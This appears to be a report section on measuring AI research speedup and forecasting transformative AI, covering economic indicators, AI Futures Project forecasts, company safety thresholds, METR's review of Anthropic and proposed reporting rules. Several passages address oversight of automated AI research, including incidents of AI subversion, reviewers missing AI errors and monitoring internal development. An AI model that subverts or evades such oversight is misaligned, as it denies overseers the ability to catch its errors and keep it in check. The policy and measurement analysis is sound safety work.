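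Still, only economic data can confirm that transformative AI has arrived, because transformative AI changes the economy and society by definition. A research speedup, a benchmark score or a stock of chips can only suggest that it is coming. The Stanford lab tracks economic results because the effects should eventually show up there. Economic figures are also very hard for an AI company to manipulate.

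The measurement problems weaken this reply only slightly, because free services and unrecorded improvements could hide a percentage point of growth but hardly growth of 20% a year. If research inside AI companies became ten times as fast and national statistics barely changed over the following decade, the most likely explanation would be that AI had not yet transformed the economy.

### Revenue and adoption

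AI revenue should rise before GDP does. A business starts paying when it starts using AI, but its output may not increase much until it has reorganised its work. AI revenue also starts from a low level, so it can multiply many times before it noticeably affects GDP.

Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion. Six weeks earlier *The Business Times* had reported only that it exceeded $40 billion, so the newer figure deserves some caution. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. On these figures, the two companies' combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output, too little to affect growth statistics noticeably. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1% in about two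 years.

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

This apparent acceleration could come entirely from the changing mix of companies. Suppose OpenAI always grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic always grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in a year when Anthropic starts with a tenth of it, and 6.8-fold when Anthropic starts with half. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep up its pace once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

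Revenue has other faults as an indicator. Annualised figures usually extrapolate from a short recent period, so an unusually good month can inflate them. More seriously, slow revenue growth doesn't rule out a research speedup. A company that kept its best model secret and moved chips from customers to researchers would earn less while making faster progress.

Surveys of adoption are easier to interpret but less informative. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Adoption figures can't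 show whether companies are still preparing for gains that will come later, as the J-curve predicts, or whether the agents aren't worth much to them.

The answers also depend on the survey. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, in which 20% and 19% of firms were using or testing AI. The first classed 60% of firms as "not applicable" and the second 51%. Such surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI but not how much. A firm with a single chatbot subscription counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to AI agents. Once most firms use AI, the share of firms using it also has little room to rise.

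If Erdil and Barnett are right that automation will spread across the economy before AI research speeds up greatly, revenue and detailed adoption data would probably be the best early indicators. If AI research speeds up first, these data would still help to show whether its results were being used in the wider economy.

### How research speedup compares

Research speedup does best on the first two questions, because it can rise before the resulting models exist and it measures the feedback loop directly. It does worst on the other two. Estimates of Anthropic's speedup range from slightly above 1 to about 2, and the company controls most of the evidence. It might want a high figure to impress investors or a low one to avoid regulation.

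| Measure | How early it moves | How close it is to the cause | How well people can measure it | How easily someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Often years ahead | A direct cause, but new methods change its value | Fairly well in total, poorly for a single model | Hard in total, easier for a single training run |
| General benchmarks | When a company publishes a new model's scores | A result of research | Precisely, but a hard test may last only about a year | Fairly easily, through training, harness and timing |
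| GDP and productivity | During the economic change or later | A distant effect | Regularly, but with delays and gaps | Very hard |
| Revenue and adoption | Before GDP, but after AI becomes useful | An effect that also pays for more compute | Revenue fairly well, adoption roughly | Revenue hard, adoption easier |
| Research speedup | Before the models that it helps to produce | Part of the feedback loop itself | Poorly, and mostly from inside companies | Easily, unless outsiders can check the records |

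## Turning a measured speedup into a forecast

To get a date from a research speedup, a forecaster must estimate how much research remains and how the speedup will change. Forecasters have only recently had measurements to base either estimate on.

### AI 2027's multipliers

*AI 2027* put several milestones within months of each other in 2027. Its *Takeoff Forecast* gave each one a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress: 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence.

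Suppose people alone would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. A constant multiplier of 5 would cut this to about ten months, and one of 25 would cut it to about two months. If the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 along the way, rising by the same percentage with each step of progress, the four years shrink to about five months. Later gaps can be just as short even if they would take people decades, because the multipliers are much larger by then.

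Forecasters can check only the low end of this scale against data. METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that all AI progress is about 1.7 times faster, or about 2 times faster for algorithms alone if progress is divided as Greenblatt does. The multipliers of 25 and above are guesses about AI that nobody has built.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, now revises its forecasts every few months. Its model first estimates when a company will have an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This estimate depends on how much effective compute such a system requires.

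This figure originally came from METR's time horizon in the model, and small changes of opinion moved the forecast date a long way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had come to think the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also cut the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

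In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. So by August they had added two other anchors, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. They prefer coding uplift because they are much less uncertain about what level of uplift an automated coder would reach.

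A simple version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

time needed = 5 months × log₂(19/1) = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The table shows how the date moves when one estimate changes.

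| Changed estimate | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4, as in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, the lower result of METR's second trial | April 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 7 months | February 2029 |
| An automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

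The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys. Lifland and colleagues estimate that reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer. Lifland and colleagues argue that the doubling time should be short even if staff exaggerate, unless the exaggeration has been growing, which it may well have been.

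All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the anchors feed into the same model, so their agreement doesn't test its other assumptions. The three forecasters still disagreed considerably. Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, all assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasters also judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027.

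### The November revision

Three months later, the same group thought research speedup was five months ahead of AI 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives a speedup of 1.7 from METR's estimates. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that high by November.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's assessment influenced them more than any other evidence.

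One of their methods is to run the model with many different assumptions and keep only the runs in which the speedup reaches 1.7 by November 2026. In the median remaining run, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. The median date is later if they also require a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because that rules out many runs in which the speedup was growing even faster.

This filtering assumes that METR's estimate is correct and relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Such a large mismatch could mean that automated research is close, that the model is badly built, or that the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations use measures including AI's judgment about experiments, staff-reported uplift and Anthropic's automation index, and give dates between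 July 2027 and mid-2028. Several use data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm METR's finding.

Cotra infers researcher uplift from the pace of AI progress. She estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of all AI progress, compute multipliers must be growing two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researcher uplift has to be the square of that, or roughly 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that uplift may now be about 10, compared with the 5.3 that Greenblatt's formula gives for a doubling at a single moment. She warns that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

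### Who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. 80,000 Hours reports that he now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's assessment a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. In April he had said that a true fourfold researcher uplift would change his mind, and METR's estimates imply almost exactly the pace his formula gives for a fourfold uplift.

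Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who once expected a slow takeoff and now sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or brings down the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano but calls such short forecasts outliers. It reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them to be a few years away.

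Earlier in 2026, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). METR's finding is only part of his case, since he had been changing his mind for three months, partly because of AI's progress on problems with checkable answers.

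Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly after METR published because he had already revised it substantially. He points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. This seems sensible for someone who had believed the companies' earlier statements. Others had reason to wait for outside confirmation because the companies were reporting on themselves.

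Most of these revisions respond to the same report, so they are not independent evidence. The forecasters also influence each other. Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her article.

Ramez Naam remains sceptical. AI 2027 predicted that by July 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Naam estimates that the equivalent figure for real research tasks inside OpenAI was about 15 minutes, or 44 times shorter, though he concedes that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. His figures also cover what AI can finish alone, whereas METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting people. His evidence therefore counts more against full automation in 2027 than against METR's estimate of the present speedup.

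Large expert surveys give much later dates. The 2047 median for machines that outperform people at every task comes from a 2023 survey, conducted before METR's finding. Sarma and colleagues note that this median was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, and that rewording the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The survey is evidence that many AI researchers expected slower progress, but it can't show how they would interpret a twofold acceleration.

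### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years. An assessment then puts a company's research speedup near 2. She thinks such a reading has a probability of 0.6 if transformative AI is coming within three years and 0.2 if it isn't. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule gives her new forecast:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 43%

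If false readings are twice as likely, the 0.2 becomes 0.4:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 = 27%

The same speedup now raises her forecast by 7 percentage points instead of 23. A low reading also becomes less informative, as the table shows.

| Probability of a reading near 2 if transformative AI isn't coming | Forecast after a reading near 2 | Forecast after a much lower reading |
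|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, a reading near 2 is equally likely whether or not transformative AI is coming, so the forecaster learns nothing from it. The indicator's usefulness therefore depends on how well the speedup is measured, no matter how directly faster research improves AI.

Better measurement can't eliminate every false alarm, because a speedup can be real and still fade. If half of the original 0.2 false-alarm rate came from measurement errors and half from real speedups that fade, perfect measurement would lower the rate to 0.1 and raise the forecast to 60%. Raising the forecast further would require evidence about whether the feedback loop sustains itself.

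She should also update only on information she didn't already have. If her 20% already took account of Anthropic's claim of a 1.5-fold speedup, METR's finding should change her forecast less than this calculation implies. If she then reads that Greenblatt and Shlegeris have revised their forecasts because of METR's finding, updating again would count the same measurement twice.

### Extrapolating from two readings

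Extrapolating a rising speedup is riskier than updating on a single reading, because the forecast depends on the difference between uncertain numbers. Lifland and colleagues use speedups of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. The gain over 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7, so it doubled every 3.3 months. At that rate, the speedup would reach 5 in July 2027. If the true speedups were 1.3 and 1.5, the gain would be doubling every eight months and the speedup would reach 5 only in late 2028. METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3, is wider than either of these changes.

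The recent data also come from one company and include only three unreleased models. Part of the rise may be a one-off jump, as Ord argues. Forecasting AI Futures quotes Anthropic as attributing the Mythos Preview gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. This is compatible with METR's view that AI became the main cause later. But a forecaster who attributes the whole year's acceleration to a feedback loop would be assuming that AI could repeat a human discovery every few months.

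### Readings to watch for

Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a coding uplift of about 3.3 in February 2027 and 6.3 in August 2027. If careful trials found values this high, they would support the forecasts of an early automated coder. If uplift were only 3 in August 2027, the gain would be doubling once a year, and the same method would put the automated coder in late 2030.

A second company's data would help too. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time, and has proposed this as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If it began to fall faster as OpenAI's agents took on more research, Anthropic's acceleration would look less peculiar to that company. But perplexity leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI would still have to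 show what caused the improvement.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete several-week software projects on its own. Anthropic's index was 26% in August 2026. A rise past 50% would be more persuasive if people had checked the ratings and the company's models were also improving faster.

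A speedup that stayed near 1.7 through the summer of 2027 would be strong evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving that year. So would a return to the old rate of improvement at Anthropic while its staff used more and more AI. But the forecasts for 2027 assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. If they pause training or restrict their agents for safety reasons, the measured pace will fall even if AI could have made research faster, so forecasters will have to exclude those months before treating the measurement as evidence against an early date.

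## Company thresholds and public disclosure

The largest AI companies have written AI's effect on their own research into their safety policies, so they may have to act on an ambiguous estimate of research speedup, while forecasters can wait for better evidence.

### What the policies require

Anthropic set its threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. According to the summary in Enter.co's *Anthropic*, the company reaches the threshold when its baseline pace of improvement doubles and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI. At that pace, it would make two years of ordinary progress in one.

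According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by that point to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. But Enter.co, relaying Gizmodo's reading of the policy, describes the security commitment as a promise to explore ambitious and possibly unconventional ways of achieving that level of security, which is easier to keep than a promise to achieve it.

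Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached a particular threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

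OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have similar thresholds. The table paraphrases their 2025 versions alongside Anthropic's current policy.

| Company and level | What reaches it | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Seek exceptional security and monitor all internal AI development |
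| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Meet a high standard of security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI outperforms human research scientists, or brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Protect the model better against theft |
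| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Protect it better still |

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while the measurable part of OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold increase. By Greenblatt's formulas, a doubling requires a researcher uplift of 5.3 and a fivefold increase requires about 34, although 34 is slightly above the range he intends the formulas for. One company could therefore reach its threshold while another with equally useful AI remains below its own.

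### From "less than a factor of 2" to the threshold

Anthropic discussed its threshold in an August 2026 risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not doubled its speed. In the public version, quoted by 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2".

METR also saw the private version, in which one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was true of that indicator, but it would have been equally true of an acceleration of 1.2, so readers couldn't tell that the company might be almost at its threshold. The survey behind Anthropic's February report had a similar fault, because its lowest answer option covered every probability below 50%.

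METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the public August report understated the overall acceleration. Cotra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

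Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In a prospectus filed on 2 November, it warned that it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, based on internal estimates and expectations of future models. Anthropic also wrote that no current model had crossed the threshold and that it was still evaluating the data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 警示：AI 递归自我改进（RSI）近在眼前*.

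In the same document, Anthropic admitted that it had not noticed or appreciated a significant acceleration until after it happened. This is a serious problem for a threshold that should give early warning, since the company has better data than anyone else.

Eight days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that the company now considered the threshold met. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic based this on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

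Playtech interprets the change as a reassessment of risk, not necessarily a technical discovery, and explains that the policy covers accelerations Anthropic expects as well as ones it has observed. The change therefore doesn't mean that research suddenly became faster between 2 and 10 November, and a forecaster would be mistaken to record 10 November as the day the speedup reached 2.

On 5 November, Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

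### Who gains from which number

Anthropic has reasons to prefer either a high or a low speedup. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company told investors that using Claude internally was "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate its own research. A high speedup supports that plan, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the share offering would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion. But a low speedup postpones expensive security work and gives regulators less reason to intervene.

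The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is modest evidence that its managers took the possibility of a doubling seriously, and weak evidence of the exact speedup. Dismissing it as advertising seems too quick, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. But companies also fill prospectuses with risks that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from such lawsuits.

A threshold also gives a company a reason to choose a favourable definition. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses for Anthropic. One company might ask whether the pace has doubled mainly because of AI, and conclude that it has crossed the threshold. Another might ask whether AI's help alone has doubled the pace. It would calculate a research speedup of 2/1.2, or 1.67, and conclude that it hasn't. On the second definition, with the same 80% share, the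 total pace would have to reach 2.67 times its old level:

research speedup = 2.67 / (1 + 0.2 × 1.67) = 2

The choice of baseline can matter as much, because Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 compared with its own past but 1.4 when other developers' models were included. In April, Anthropic (2026) published a clearer definition of its threshold after readers pointed out unclear language. The new definition left less room for interpretation before the dispute over the August report, but Anthropic writes its own policy and can revise it again.

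### The case for redaction

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information behind them. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR reports that Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

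Companies have a good reason to hide their methods. If a rival learned which change to pretraining had a compute multiplier of 3, it could copy the change without paying for the experiments that led to it. Other companies would then progress faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was measuring.

The reason is weaker for totals. A rival that learns Anthropic's acceleration is 1.97 still doesn't know how to reproduce it. The rival might put more effort into automating research after seeing the number, but Anthropic's own statements to investors could have the same effect.

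Companies can keep information from competitors without keeping it from governments. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that Congress should want to see METR's full report. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and presents the assessment as an example of why outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Such evaluators would see more, but the public would learn more only if the companies gave up some of their power to redact.

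### Metrics for companies, governments and outsiders

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics so that nobody has to rely on a single number. Some track how much of the research AI does. Others track the pace of progress, including whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research, and the rest track whether people can still oversee the work.

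The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to capital, mainly compute, rather than staff. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $1 billion on compute has a capital share of 50%. If its compute spending later rises to $4 billion and its spending on researchers stays the same, the share is 80%. That rise could mean that AI has taken over much of the researchers' work or only that the experiments have grown, so the company would also have to report how it divides its compute between experiments and AI labour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider both figures relatively easy to collect.

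Data on how many hours researchers spend on each kind of work could greatly improve speedup estimates based on code. Rai reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of the job, and his equations give very different results depending on how easily extra code replaces other work.

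| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 96% | 12.2 |

For the earlier eightfold rise, the same three elasticities gave uplifts between 2.75 and 2.91. Time records would help show which row is most accurate, but the company would have to decide whether directing an agent counts as coding. The records also wouldn't show whether the extra code was useful.

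For an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a company would re-examine finished AI work and look for errors that human reviewers had missed. Suppose it checks 1,000 changes and finds that 30 originally contained serious errors, and that reviewers missed 10 of those, or a third. If that fraction rises as research gets faster, some of the speedup may come from less careful checking, and the company may lose part of it later repairing the damage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be especially concerned if missed errors increased while AI took on more high-stakes decisions. They expect retrospectives to take more effort than any of their other oversight metrics.

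They divide the work of collecting the metrics as follows.

| Who | Purpose | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compare progress in automating safety research and capabilities research | Tests on research tasks; staff surveys |
| Companies | Check whether people can still oversee the research | AI's use in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
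| Companies | Measure how much research AI does | Number of researchers; division of compute; capital share |
| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, possibly combining figures for the whole industry | AI's use in high-stakes decisions; incidents of AI subversion; division of compute; capital share |
| Outside researchers | Make independent estimates and build tools | Public data on compute and staff; time-tracking software; better surveys |

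Industry-wide figures protect each company's secrets, but they could hide the speedup at the most important company. If three companies have research speedups of 1.1, 1.1 and 2.3, their average is 1.5, and outsiders would not learn that one company had more than doubled its pace. Governments would need the separate figures even if they published only the average.

### Reporting laws and a speed limit

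In September 2026, Chan and a different group of co-authors asked policymakers to consider making such reports compulsory. They want companies to give governments and outside auditors standardised information on three subjects. The first is how strongly compute, data and other bottlenecks limit progress, including how research spending is split between people, experiments and AI labour. The second is AI's share of research contributions and the growth in algorithmic efficiency, so that governments could detect the start of an intelligence explosion. The third is how companies decide to give AI a larger role internally, along with any incidents involving internal models.

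According to the same article, existing mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover AI's use in a company's own research or doesn't specify which indicators to report. For example, since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But it doesn't require them to report a research speedup, and it doesn't define how to calculate one.

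Amodei has proposed a mandatory waiting period that wouldn't depend on measuring the speedup. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help with research on future models, except for safety work. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

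An inspector could check compliance with such a rule using records of when training ended and when staff first used the model for research, and would not need to estimate what the company would have achieved without AI. The inspector would still have to decide which models advance the frontier and which work counts as safety research.

Burtsev's model gives a rough idea of how a waiting period would affect the doubling time. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year delay, the minimum doubling time was ten months. If the whole waiting period adds to that delay, 14 days would lengthen the doubling time to about 11 months and 90 days to about 15.
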